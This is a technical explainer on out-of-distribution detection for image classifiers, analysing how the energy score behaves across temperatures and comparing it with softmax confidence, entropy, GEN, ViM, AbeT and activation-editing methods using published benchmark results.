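The low-temperature limit follows from the bounds on the score:

f_max ≤ S_T ≤ f_max + T log K

As T goes to zero, the two bounds meet at the largest logit, so energy becomes the maximum logit score.

For a large T, each f_i/T is small, and exp(f_i/T) is approximately 1 + f_i/T + f_i²/(2T²). Let m be the mean of the logits and q the mean of their squares. Summing over the K logits gives

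sum_i exp(f_i/T) ≈ K [ 1 + m/T + q/(2T²) ]

Taking the logarithm with log(1 + u) ≈ u − u²/2, and multiplying by T, gives

S_T ≈ T log K + m + (q − m²)/(2T)

The quantity q − m² is the variance of the logits. The term T log K is the same for every input, so at high temperature, energy ranks inputs by their mean logit, with a correction of variance/(2T) that shrinks as T grows.

Between the two limits, the score changes with T at a rate equal to the entropy of the softmax probabilities at that temperature:

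dS_T/dT = H_T

Entropy is never negative, so every input's score rises with T, but inputs with evenly spread probabilities gain the most. This is awkward for a detector, because an even spread is often a sign of an unfamiliar input.

Softmax confidence behaves differently. At temperature T, its logarithm is (f_max − S_T)/T, and for a large T the confidence itself is approximately

1/K + (f_max − m)/(K T)

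At a high temperature, softmax confidence therefore ranks inputs by the gap between their largest and mean logits, while at a low temperature it ranks them by the gap between their two largest logits. In the earlier toy example, confidence at T = 1 wrongly ranked the husky (10, 10, 0) below the unknown object (3, 0, 0) because the husky's top two logits were tied. At a high T the tie hardly matters, and confidence ranks the two correctly because the husky's largest logit is 3.3 above its mean, compared with 2 for the unknown object.

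This may partly explain the success of ODIN, an earlier detector that combines high-temperature softmax confidence with small changes to the input image. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, ODIN had an average FPR95 of 35.7%, compared with 51.0% for plain softmax confidence. But a high temperature may not help the energy score even when it helps softmax confidence, because at high temperatures confidence subtracts the mean logit, while energy approaches it.

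### Why T = 1 can fail with cosine similarities

A familiar input might have similarities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.17 to three class prototypes, and an unfamiliar one 0.24, 0.23 and 0.22. The familiar input clearly matches one class, but the unfamiliar input, which matches none of them well, has a slightly higher average similarity, 0.230 compared with 0.217.

| T | Energy, familiar | Energy, unfamiliar | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, unfamiliar |
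|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.300 | 0.244 | 0.99999 | 0.665 |
| 0.1 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.635 | 0.367 |
| 1 | 1.317 | 1.329 | 0.362 | 0.337 |

Energy ranks the two inputs correctly at T = 0.01 but wrongly at T = 1, with the order changing at about T = 0.14. Softmax confidence ranks them correctly at all three temperatures, even though its values at T = 1 are so close to one third that they look uninformative.

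The expansion reproduces the scores at T = 1. For the familiar input, log 3 is 1.099, the mean is 0.217 and half the variance is 0.002. The unrounded terms add up to 1.317. For the unfamiliar input, half the variance is smaller, at 0.00003, but the mean is enough higher that the total score is also higher. A temperature of 1 would be harmless for classifier logits that differ by 5 or 10, but it is already high for these similarities, which differ by at most 0.13.

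A long list of classes makes the problem worse. Suppose CLIP compares a photograph with 1,000 class names. A familiar photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to its own class name and 0.20 to each of the other 999, while an unfamiliar one has 0.20 to all 1,000. The largest similarity separates the two photographs by 0.1. The energy score separates them by 0.031 at T = 0.01, 0.0003 at T = 0.05 and 0.0001 at T = 1. It still ranks the two correctly, but ordinary differences in average similarity between photographs would easily outweigh a gap of 0.0001.

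The matching class contributes more to the sum than all the others together if its lead g satisfies

g > T log(N − 1)

If the matching class leads each of 999 other classes by 0.1, its term in the energy sum exceeds all of theirs combined only when T is below about 0.0145. The same condition determines whether softmax gives the matching class a probability above one half at temperature T. This is a reason to score at the training temperature, τ. If training has made the model confident about most familiar inputs at τ, the matching class also dominates their energy scores at T = τ. The argument is weaker when the detector uses far more reference vectors than the model compared in training, or when the model is unsure about many familiar inputs.

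### Temperatures used with cosine models

The temperatures in use with cosine models differ by a factor of 100, partly because the models and scores differ.

At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, the energy score is close to the largest similarity whenever one class name fits clearly better than the rest. With 1,000 class names, the score can still exceed the largest similarity by up to 0.069, which is large if the similarities differ by only about 0.1.

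Burapacheep and Li use a temperature of 0.05 for INK, half the training temperature of their CIFAR networks. With 100 classes, the matching prototype needs a lead of about 0.23 to dominate the sum. Training at 0.1 encourages much larger leads, so 0.05 is still fairly low for these embeddings, although it would be high for CLIP.

Ming and colleagues use T = 1 for maximum concept matching, which is softmax confidence computed from CLIP's similarities to the class names. Because these similarities lie within a narrow range, the score ranks images roughly by the largest similarity minus the average. Replacing softmax confidence with energy but leaving T at 1 would rank them by average similarity. A poor result would be evidence against energy at T = 1, but would show little about energy at CLIP's own temperature.

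### Two experiments with opposite results

Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at temperatures from 1 to 1,000. FPR95 rose with temperature, so they recommended T = 1, which leaves no parameter to tune. They did not test temperatures below 1. With ten classes, lowering T from 1 to 0 changes the score by at most 2.3, so lower temperatures would probably have affected FPR95 less than higher ones did.

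Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They use T = 1,000 and report that the best value is around 750, with little change above that. "Semantically coherent" means that the benchmark sorts test images by what they show, so a photograph of a dog from another dataset counts as familiar to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

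Their networks also learn from unlabelled images, which mix known and unknown classes. Training sorts all the images into clusters (1,024 for CIFAR-10). If more than 80% of a cluster belongs to one known class, the cluster's unlabelled images join that class. For the remaining unlabelled images, the networks learn to give every class the same probability, as in Outlier Exposure.

The table shows average results over six OOD test sets for this method and for UDG, an earlier method that forms its clusters by distance between embeddings.

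| Method | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDG | Softmax confidence | 36.22% | 93.78% |
| UDG | Energy, T = 1 | 34.90% | 90.65% |
| UDG | Energy, T = 1,000 | 21.57% | 92.44% |
| Lu and colleagues | Softmax confidence | 13.55% | 95.56% |
| Lu and colleagues | Energy, T = 1 | 12.86% | 96.05% |
| Lu and colleagues | Energy, T = 1,000 | 8.53% | 96.47% |

Raising the temperature improved both metrics for both methods. FPR95 fell by 13.3 percentage points for UDG and 4.3 for the new method. For UDG, though, softmax confidence still had the highest AUROC.

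Liu and colleagues explain their results by saying that a large T makes the scores harder to tell apart, while Lu and colleagues say that it smooths the score distribution and widens the gap. Neither explanation is sufficient, because squeezing or stretching all the scores would leave their order, and therefore FPR95, unchanged, so the temperature must have changed how the images rank against each other.

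The expansion suggests how this could help one network and hurt another. When weight decay has brought the mean logit of every image close to zero, energy at a high temperature ranks images by the variance of their logits. Consider two outputs from a ten-class network, both with a mean of zero:

| Output | Logits | Energy score at T = 1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 twice, −1 eight times | 4.72 | 4.00 |
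| B | 5.4 once, −0.6 nine times | 5.42 | 3.24 |

Raising T from 1 to 1,000 moves A above B in the ranking. This corrects the order if A is a familiar photograph that could show either of two classes and B is an unfamiliar object. It introduces an error if A is an unfamiliar object that resembles two classes and B is a clear familiar photograph.

Training on outliers makes the first case more likely. It pushes the logits of outliers towards equality, which lowers their variance. If unfamiliar test images respond in the same way, high variance becomes a good sign of familiarity. An ordinary classifier has had no such training, so an unfamiliar image can still produce several large positive and negative logits.

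Lu and colleagues also report a result that fits this explanation badly, an FPR95 of 34.96% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone with ordinary cross-entropy. It apparently also uses T = 1,000, since the UDG result listed beside it is the one for that temperature. Their main comparison gives 50.03% for energy on an ordinary classifier. If the temperature accounts for the difference, a high T also helped without any outlier training. But the two classifiers have different accuracies, 94.94% and 94.42%, so they are probably separate networks, and the comparison doesn't isolate the temperature. Scoring one ordinary network at both temperatures on both sets of benchmarks would settle the question.

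Rounding may also affect the scores at T = 1,000. For ten classes, the logarithm in the energy formula is about 2.3, and single-precision numbers near 2.3 are about 0.00000024 apart. Multiplying by 1,000 increases that spacing to 0.00024. The scores of A and B differ by only 0.00038 at this temperature, so rounding could produce ties between pairs with closer scores, or even reverse their order. Double precision avoids the problem with almost no overhead.

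### A separate temperature for each input

The methods so far use one temperature for all inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) introduces AbeT, which computes a separate temperature T(x) for each image. A small added layer takes the image's embedding and outputs T(x), a number between 0 and 1. The class logits are cosine similarities divided by T(x).

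The layer learns through the ordinary cross-entropy loss. A low temperature raises the network's confidence, which reduces the loss when the prediction is right but increases it when the prediction is wrong. T(x) should therefore be high for images that are hard for the network to classify. The layer added only 64 parameters to a network with 275,572.

Using T(x) in the usual energy formula creates a problem. The formula contains the temperature twice, once inside the exponentials and once in front of the logarithm:

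S(x) = T(x) log sum_i exp(cos_i / T(x))

With a single temperature for all inputs, the factor in front can't change the ranking. With a different temperature for each input it can, and the complete score rises with T(x), because its rate of change is the entropy. A hard image therefore gets a higher score than an easy one with the same similarities. LeVine and colleagues leave out the factor in front. With the sign changed so that higher means more familiar, their score is

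AbeT score = log sum_i exp(cos_i / T(x))

Suppose two images both have a similarity of 0.9 to one class and −0.1 to nine others, and the network gives the first a temperature of 0.03 and the second 0.3. If the log-sum-exp is multiplied by the temperature, the scores are 0.90 and 0.98, so the second, harder image looks more familiar. Without that multiplication, the scores are 30 and 3.3, which reverses the order.

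The AbeT score is roughly the largest similarity divided by T(x). Cosine logits discard the embedding's length, and 1/T(x) is a learned replacement for that length.

LeVine and colleagues found that leaving out the front factor lowered FPR95 by a relative 28.8% on CIFAR-10, 59.0% on CIFAR-100 and 24.8% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, AbeT's FPR95 of 31.2% implies a value of about 76% with the factor left in, which is worse than their figure for ordinary energy. Learning the temperature therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement if the formula keeps the front factor.

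The network never sees unfamiliar images during training, but LeVine and colleagues suggest that it learns from its mistakes on familiar ones. In their plots of CIFAR-10 embeddings, unfamiliar images lie near the centre, where misclassified familiar images are also more common. A temperature layer that responds to misclassified images may therefore respond to unfamiliar ones as well. LeVine and colleagues call this intuition, not proof. It also implies a weakness, because a network that makes hardly any mistakes on its training images provides little training signal for raising the temperature.

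The FPR95 values below are averages over four OOD test sets. AbeT takes its learned temperature from GODIN, an earlier method. ASH is an add-on that simplifies the network's internal activations before scoring.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 39.70% | 70.57% | 71.03% |
| GODIN | 26.88% | 47.06% | 52.79% |
| AbeT | 12.51% | 31.19% | 40.00% |
| Energy + ASH | 20.05% | 37.61% | 16.78% |
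| AbeT + ASH | 10.99% | 30.64% | 3.71% |

AbeT does much better than plain energy on all three datasets, but it also uses a newly trained network with cosine logits instead of ordinary ones. On ImageNet, energy with ASH does much better than AbeT alone.

The improvement LeVine and colleagues report for AbeT depends on the version of the paper. They claim an average reduction in FPR95, compared with the state of the art, of 35.39% in the first version (January 2024), 43.43% in the abstract of the April 2025 version, and 47.32% in the abstract on the NeurIPS conference site. All three are relative reductions, so they are not the number of extra unfamiliar images AbeT catches out of every hundred.

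The choice of baseline accounts for at least part of the disagreement. The first version reports reductions of 53.46%, 33.72% and 20.61% on the three datasets, which average 35.93%, slightly more than its headline figure. The first two match a comparison between AbeT and GODIN. The third doesn't match the table, where the drop from 52.79% to 40.00% is a reduction of 24.2%. Comparing AbeT + ASH with energy + ASH gives an average reduction of 47.2%, close to the figure on the conference site. The results for individual datasets are more informative than any of the headline figures, since the 47.2% average combines a reduction of 78% on ImageNet with one of 19% on CIFAR-100.

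AbeT also works on individual pixels. On LostAndFound, a set of street scenes with unexpected objects on the road, it had an FPR95 of 3.4%, compared with 15.6% for the maximum logit. PEBAL, a method that trains on outliers, reached 0.8%.

AbeT needs the extra layer from the start of training. *ATS* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues, 2024) applies adaptive temperatures to post-hoc detectors, which work with an already trained network.

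### Choosing T without OOD data

The natural starting point is the training temperature, which is T = 1 on the raw logits for an ordinary classifier and about 0.01 on the raw similarities for CLIP. One can check whether this value is reasonable on a set of familiar images. For most of them, the lead of the correct class should exceed T log(N − 1). Otherwise, the sum depends mostly on classes that the image does not show.

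Another option is temperature scaling, a standard method for making a classifier's probabilities more accurate. It chooses the temperature that minimizes cross-entropy on familiar validation images and requires no unfamiliar data. Because it optimizes the probabilities rather than the energy score, it gives a sensible scale for T but doesn't guarantee good detection.

A direct test of detection needs stand-ins for unfamiliar images. Using images from known classes that have been left out is closer to the near-OOD problem than using noisy copies, as Burapacheep and Li did. With CLIP, the user can do this without retraining by deleting, for example, 20 of 100 class names, treating photographs of those classes as unfamiliar, and repeating the test with other deletions. An ordinary classifier would need retraining for each set of deleted classes, since it has already learned features for them.

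If several temperatures perform about equally well on such tests, a low one is the safer choice for cosine similarities. At a low temperature, the score nearly equals the largest similarity, which depends little on the number of classes or on the average similarity. The threshold has to be set again after any change in T. In the three-prototype example, raising T from 0.01 to 1 increased the familiar input's score from 0.300 to 1.317 with the same image and network.

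Tuning T on the OOD test sets can produce a value that suits only those sets. For example, a test set might contain unfamiliar inputs like (0.31, 0.05, 0.04), which match one class well. Relative to the familiar input from before, (0.30, 0.18, 0.17), energy ranks these inputs too high at T = 0.01 but correctly at T = 0.1 and T = 1. A developer who saw only these results might choose T = 1. The detector would then fail on inputs like (0.24, 0.23, 0.22), which require T below about 0.14.

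Picking the temperature with the best result also makes a detector look better than it is. If ten temperatures were equally good and their measured FPR95 values varied independently with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of the ten would look about 1.5 points better than average by luck. The bias is usually smaller because all the temperatures are tested on the same images, so their errors largely coincide.

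Temperature distorts comparisons between methods more. Lu and colleagues describe no separate validation data for choosing T = 1,000. Their results barely change above T = 750, so the exact value matters little, but choosing a high temperature over T = 1 matters a great deal. Their main comparison reports 8.53% for their own method and 36.22% for UDG, a difference of 27.7 points, but the UDG figure uses softmax confidence. When both methods use the same high-temperature energy score, as in the paper's separate comparison of scores, the difference shrinks to 13.0 points.

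## For softmax classifiers, when does energy beat entropy and distance scores?

The energy score works best when unfamiliar images produce low logits, which is common for far-OOD images and less common for near-OOD ones. Distance scores can do better when an unfamiliar image differs from the training data in ways that don't affect the logits. The first experiments showed a large advantage for energy over softmax confidence, but later tests showed that this advantage depends on the network's architecture and training. Few studies compare energy directly with entropy.

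### The first tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The usual evidence for energy comes from Liu and colleagues' 2020 experiments. The table shows their results without fine-tuning, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Training images | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 51.04% | 90.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 33.01% | 91.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 37.08% | 93.27% |
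| CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | 80.41% | 75.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 73.60% | 79.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 54.04% | 84.12% |

On CIFAR-10, energy lowered FPR95 by 18 points compared with softmax confidence but raised AUROC by only one point. On textures and house numbers, AUROC fell. The two metrics probably differ because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of familiar images. Softmax confidence is lowest for images that the classifier can't clearly assign to one class, and this classifier misclassified 5.16% of its test images. A small group of hard-to-classify birds and ships could therefore lower the threshold. Energy doesn't penalize ambiguity, so its threshold can be stricter even if its overall ranking is hardly better.

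Energy's average gain over softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 comes mostly from one of the six test datasets. On cropped scene photographs from the LSUN collection, energy's FPR95 was 31 points lower. On the other five datasets it was 1.9 points lower on average, and on house numbers energy was slightly worse.

These tests use LSUN twice, once with cropped images and once with shrunk ones. With the CIFAR-100 classifier, energy wrongly accepted 35% of the cropped images and 79% of the shrunk ones, while the Mahalanobis distance accepted 91% and 21%. Which score did better therefore depended on how the images had been prepared. Shrinking may leave traces in the pixels that affect the embedding but have little effect on the logits.

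The Mahalanobis distance also did well on textures and house numbers, but badly on ordinary scenes. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 69% on Places365 scene photographs, compared with 40% for energy. The distance seems to detect unusual image statistics better than unusual content.

Energy beat softmax confidence most clearly on a classifier trained on house numbers. Energy's FPR95 was lower on all six OOD datasets, averaging 13.8% compared with 22.5% for softmax confidence.

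### Near-OOD and far-OOD images on ImageNet

Burapacheep and Li compared scores on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet with cross-entropy. The far-OOD figures below are averages over iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures, and OpenImage-O (varied web photographs). NINCO is the near-OOD set.

| Score | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | NINCO FPR95 | NINCO AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
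| Softmax confidence | 51.45% | 85.25% | 56.87% | 79.95% |
| Energy | 38.39% | 89.92% | 60.58% | 79.70% |
| Mahalanobis | 62.91% | 61.63% | 78.83% | 62.38% |

Energy clearly beats softmax confidence on far-OOD images. On NINCO it is nearly four points worse by FPR95 and about equal by AUROC.

The formulas suggest why. The energy score equals f_max + R, where f_max is the largest logit and R = log sum_i exp(f_i − f_max), while the log of softmax confidence is −R. R is large when several classes compete. Energy counts this competition in the image's favour, softmax confidence counts it against the image, and the maximum logit ignores it. Three imaginary ImageNet outputs show the consequences:

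| Image | f_max | R | Energy score | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 15.0 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 0.61 |
| Far-OOD | 9.0 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 0.74 |
| Near-OOD | 14.5 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 0.22 |

A far-OOD image has few of the features that the network has learned to detect, so all its logits are low. Energy reflects this, but softmax confidence doesn't because it depends only on the differences between logits. A near-OOD image might show an animal that resembles several known species. Its logits are nearly as high as those of a familiar image, so the only useful sign that it is OOD is the competition between classes. Negative energy increases with that competition, so it ranks the unfamiliar animal as more in-distribution than the familiar one.

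OpenOOD, the benchmark that supplies many of these test sets, also shows a gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) reproduces energy's AUROC from OpenOOD's continuously updated report and adds two architectures, EfficientNet-B7 (another convolutional network) and ViT-B-16 (a vision transformer). Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

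| Training images | ResNet | EfficientNet-B7 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6% / 91.2% | 97.4% / 98.9% | 90.9% / 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.9% / 79.8% | 87.5% / 86.9% | 88.8% / 87.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.5% / 90.9% | 75.0% / 86.5% | 69.7% / 83.5% |
| ImageNet | 75.9% / 89.5% | 65.2% / 81.7% | 62.9% / 78.7% |

The gap is wide on ImageNet, small on CIFAR-10 and slightly reversed on CIFAR-100. Labels such as "near" and "far" describe how similar the images look to people, but a network may represent them differently.

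### The best logit score changes with the network

The opposite signs of R also matter when the test images stay the same and the network changes. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, tested six publicly available ImageNet classifiers on six OOD datasets. These are the average FPR95 values:

| Network | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
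|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 56.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% |
| Vision Transformer | 45.2% | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| Eva | 40.9% | 36.6% | 34.8% |

Of the three scores, energy is best on two networks, the maximum logit on three, and softmax confidence on one. Energy looks worse by AUROC, where softmax confidence beats it on every network except MobileNetV3 and averages 82.1% against energy's 80.7%.

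ResNet-50d is a close relative of the ResNet-50 in Burapacheep and Li's tests, yet energy compares differently with softmax confidence on the two networks. Energy's far-OOD FPR95 was 13 points lower than that of softmax confidence on ResNet-50, but it is eight points higher on ResNet-50d. The OOD datasets differ, which may account for some of the reversal.

To find out how the networks differ, Shijo and colleagues sorted each image's 1,000 logits from highest to lowest and checked how well the logit at each rank distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images. In some networks the 190th-highest logit worked about as well as the highest. At other ranks the two groups overlapped almost completely, and at some the unfamiliar images had higher logits. Energy gives every logit a positive weight, which is wrong at the ranks where unfamiliar images have higher logits.

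The paper's own method, ATLI, picks the 100 most useful ranks for each network and gives each a plus or minus sign. To choose them, it uses blends of two training images and artificial embeddings from the edges of the training data as stand-ins for unfamiliar data. ATLI lowered the average FPR95 to 47.8%, compared with 54.5% for the maximum logit and 56.4% for energy. But the choice of stand-ins matters. With the artificial embeddings alone, ATLI's FPR95 on ResNet-50d was 95%.

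Training can change the results even when the architecture stays the same. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes an earlier study by Krumpl and others of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The study tested 21 detectors, and none was best for every recipe. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to that of the original training recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gained accuracy through strong regularization, such as training on blended images.

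A less controlled comparison comes from Guglielmo and Masana, who retrained the CIFAR networks for one of their experiments. Their CIFAR-10 networks reached only 82% accuracy, and energy's far-OOD AUROC was 84.9%, compared with 91.2% for OpenOOD's own networks. Their CIFAR-100 networks reached 55% accuracy, and the AUROC was 67.9%, compared with 79.8% for OpenOOD's. Energy seems to detect far-OOD inputs less well when the classifier is weak.

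The number of classes also matters, mainly because softmax confidence works less well as a score when there are many. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that confidence and the maximum logit often perform similarly on CIFAR-10, while the maximum logit can be much better on ImageNet. Energy shares this advantage, but the upper limit of R rises with the number of classes, so the lower logits can distort the ranking more.

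### Entropy and generalized entropy

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Burapacheep and Li include the entropy score in these comparisons. Most of the evidence about entropy comes from comparisons with softmax confidence.

*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), a paper about a new training loss, reports energy and entropy scores for six sets of CIFAR-10 models. Entropy's AUROC was higher in every case, but only by 0.15 to 0.54 percentage points. The training loss had a much larger effect than the choice of score. On house numbers, entropy's AUROC was 88.4% after ordinary cross-entropy training and 94.9% with the new loss. With ordinary training, the standard deviation across random seeds was 3.4 points, also much larger than the difference between the two scores.

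Two papers with the main title *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* disagree slightly about how much entropy helps. The 2019 paper found that switching from softmax confidence to entropy improved detection with ordinary networks. Its 2020 successor concluded that the improvement was not significant because these networks are overconfident. Entropy helped much more when networks were trained with IsoMax, a different loss that makes them spread their probabilities widely.

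Entropy differs from softmax confidence only in that it also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed among the other classes. If the top class has probability 0.999, there is hardly any left to distribute. If it has 0.9, entropy is 0.33 when one other class has the rest, 0.54 when nine classes share it equally, and 1.02 when 999 do. Entropy and confidence could therefore differ more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, how energy compares with confidence is probably a fair guide to how it compares with entropy.

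GEN, a generalized entropy score, has a better record. With the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar, it is

GEN score = −sum_i [p_i(x) (1 − p_i(x))]^γ

where γ is a small number such as 0.1 and the sum covers only the most probable classes (the top 10% in the version that Shijo and colleagues describe). The small exponent makes tiny probabilities count. A class with a probability of one in a thousand contributes 0.50 to the sum, and one with a probability of one in a million contributes 0.25. In ordinary entropy, their contributions are 0.007 and 0.00001, so both practically vanish.

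GEN had a lower FPR95 than energy on all of the six ImageNet networks except MobileNetV3. Across the six, GEN's FPR95 averaged 50.5%, compared with 56.4% for energy, and its AUROC averaged 85.3%, nearly five points higher than energy's. A score that uses only the softmax probabilities can therefore beat energy, even though softmax discards the overall level of the logits. This is less surprising if every image's logits average close to zero, because the probabilities then determine the energy score too. GEN uses the small probabilities differently, and treats an even spread as a sign that the image is out-of-distribution.

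### What distance scores see and logits miss

On Burapacheep and Li's ImageNet classifier, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 52% on OpenImage-O, barely above chance. Results like this once suggested that the method did not work on ImageNet. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, later work fixed much of the problem by normalizing the embeddings first. Raw embeddings vary in length as well as direction, and a shared covariance matrix may describe that variation poorly. Such results are therefore weak evidence against distance scores in general.

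ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines energy with a distance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, start from the observation that the embeddings of training images vary mostly along a limited number of main directions. They compute these directions once and split each new embedding into a part that lies along them and a remainder, the residual. A long residual means that the image has unusual features, whether or not those features affect any logit. With the sign reversed so that higher means more familiar, their score ranks images in the same order as

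ViM score = energy score − α × length of the residual

The constant α brings the two terms to a similar scale. It equals the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual length. If these averages are 15 and 5, α is 3. Energy alone would not separate two images that both have an energy score of 14, but if their residual lengths are 4 and 9, their ViM scores would be 2 and −13.

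The residual doesn't use class information, which is a weakness when familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ only subtly. Wang and colleagues found that residual-based scores did well on textures but poorly on iNaturalist, where the detector has to distinguish similar species. ViM restores the class information by adding energy to the residual. On BiT, a large convolutional network, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.9% over four OOD datasets, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier method.

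In Burapacheep and Li's results, ViM also beats energy on far-OOD FPR95, mostly because of textures, but it does not beat energy on NINCO. The two scores are practically tied on far-OOD AUROC at 90%, but ViM's AUROC of 86.5% on textures looks wrong. Its FPR95 there is 10.5%, so at least 95% of ImageNet images outscore 89.5% of the textures, which already guarantees an AUROC of at least 85%. The reported value is possible only if the remaining textures outscore nearly every ImageNet image. A misprint is more likely, in which case ViM's true average is higher.

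The residual also usually helped in Shijo and colleagues' tests. ViM had a lower FPR95 than energy on five of the six networks, though the difference was negligible on the Swin Transformer. On the sixth, MobileNetV3, its FPR95 was 11 points higher.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a pattern behind such exceptions by measuring "neural collapse", the tendency of a well-trained classifier to gather each class's embeddings tightly around the class mean and to line these means up with the last layer's weight vectors. Detectors based on prototypes or class boundaries did better when the collapse was stronger, while those based on gradients or the overall shape of the data did better when it was weaker. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the embeddings caught up as the images became less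 familiar. On fine-tuned vision transformers, residual-based scores mostly did best.

They then used eight measurements of collapse to predict which detectors would suit a new network, without any OOD data for it. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional architecture, VGG-13, and used it to shortlist detectors for another, ResNet-18. The best detector on each shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single detector did. This is promising, but the user still has to choose from the shortlist, and the study ranked detectors by measures other than AUROC and FPR95.

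Earlier layers of the network may also contain useful information. Guglielmo and Masana applied the energy formula to the activations of every hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The best layer had a far-OOD AUROC of 96.0%, compared with 91.2% for the logits. However, they used the OOD test data both to choose that layer and to decide whether high or low energy meant "familiar". When they combined all the layers without using that data, the best result was 89.0%, which is worse than the plain energy score on the logits.

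### Editing the activations before computing energy

Another way to improve energy scores is to change the embedding before the last layer turns it into logits, as ReAct, ASH and SCALE do. Each number in the embedding is the activation of one unit in the network. All three methods rely on familiar images tending to produce moderate activations in many units, while unfamiliar ones may produce a few extreme activations that happen to raise some class's logit.

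Suppose a logit is the sum of four activations. A familiar image has (3, 3, 3, 3) and an unfamiliar one has (11, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so both get a logit of 12.

ReAct caps every activation at a limit. With a limit of 3.5, the familiar image keeps its logit of 12 and the unfamiliar image's logit drops to 4.5.

ASH removes the smaller activations and, in one common version, multiplies the rest by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the activations before and after the removal. If it removes half of them, the familiar image's sum falls from 12 to 6, which gives a factor of 7.4 and a logit of 44. The unfamiliar image's sum falls only from 12 to 11.5, so its factor is 2.8 and its logit is 33. The multiplication corrects the ranking, since removal alone would give the familiar image the lower logit, 6 compared with 11.5.

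SCALE therefore keeps the multiplication and drops the removal. Using the same factors on all four activations gives logits of 89 and 34. SCALE doesn't change the classifier's predictions, because it multiplies every activation by the same number. ReAct and ASH can change them, unless the system takes its prediction from the original activations and uses the edited ones only for the OOD score.

In *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) analyse how to choose the clipping limits for BATS, a related method that sets them using the mean and standard deviation of each feature stored in batch normalization layers. Clipping makes the energy scores of familiar images vary less, but it also distorts them. If a feature follows a bell curve, clipping it at two standard deviations from the mean removes 8% of its variance and lowers the average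 activation by less than 0.01 standard deviations. Clipping at one standard deviation removes 48% and lowers the average by 0.08. Limits that are too tight make familiar and unfamiliar images hard to tell apart. Zhu and colleagues found that moderate clipping worked best, and reported an average FPR95 on ImageNet up to 5.1 points lower than the best earlier method.

On Burapacheep and Li's ResNet-50, ReAct lowered energy's far-OOD FPR95 from 38.4% to 26.3%, and ASH lowered it to 19.5%. Both edits also removed energy's disadvantage on NINCO, where FPR95 was 55.9% with ReAct and 53.0% with ASH, compared with 56.9% for softmax confidence.

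The gains don't carry over reliably to other networks. In Shijo and colleagues' tests, ReAct improved energy's FPR95 by 0.6 to 3.2 points on four of the six networks, but worsened it from 64% to 86% on EfficientNetV2. SCALE's FPR95 on that network was 90%, and it improved on plain energy only for ResNet-50d.

One possible reason is that these methods were designed around networks with ReLU units, whose activations are never negative. EfficientNetV2 uses a smoother function that allows slightly negative values, so its embeddings may not show the expected contrast between many moderate activations and a few extreme ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because ReAct also made energy worse on ResNet-50d, which uses ReLU. Anyone using such an edit should first check that it helps on their own network.

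### A classifier for plant diseases

Most of these results come from a few standard image datasets. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested a more specialized classifier, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy". It was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on about 8,500 leaf photographs. The out-of-distribution images showed cars, textures and flowers.

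| Score | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |

Using energy barely changed these AUROC values, although the paper calls it a "meaningful improvement". Both scores were near chance on cars and below chance on flowers, so flowers tended to score as more familiar than apple leaves. FPR95 was at least 94% for both scores on all three datasets.

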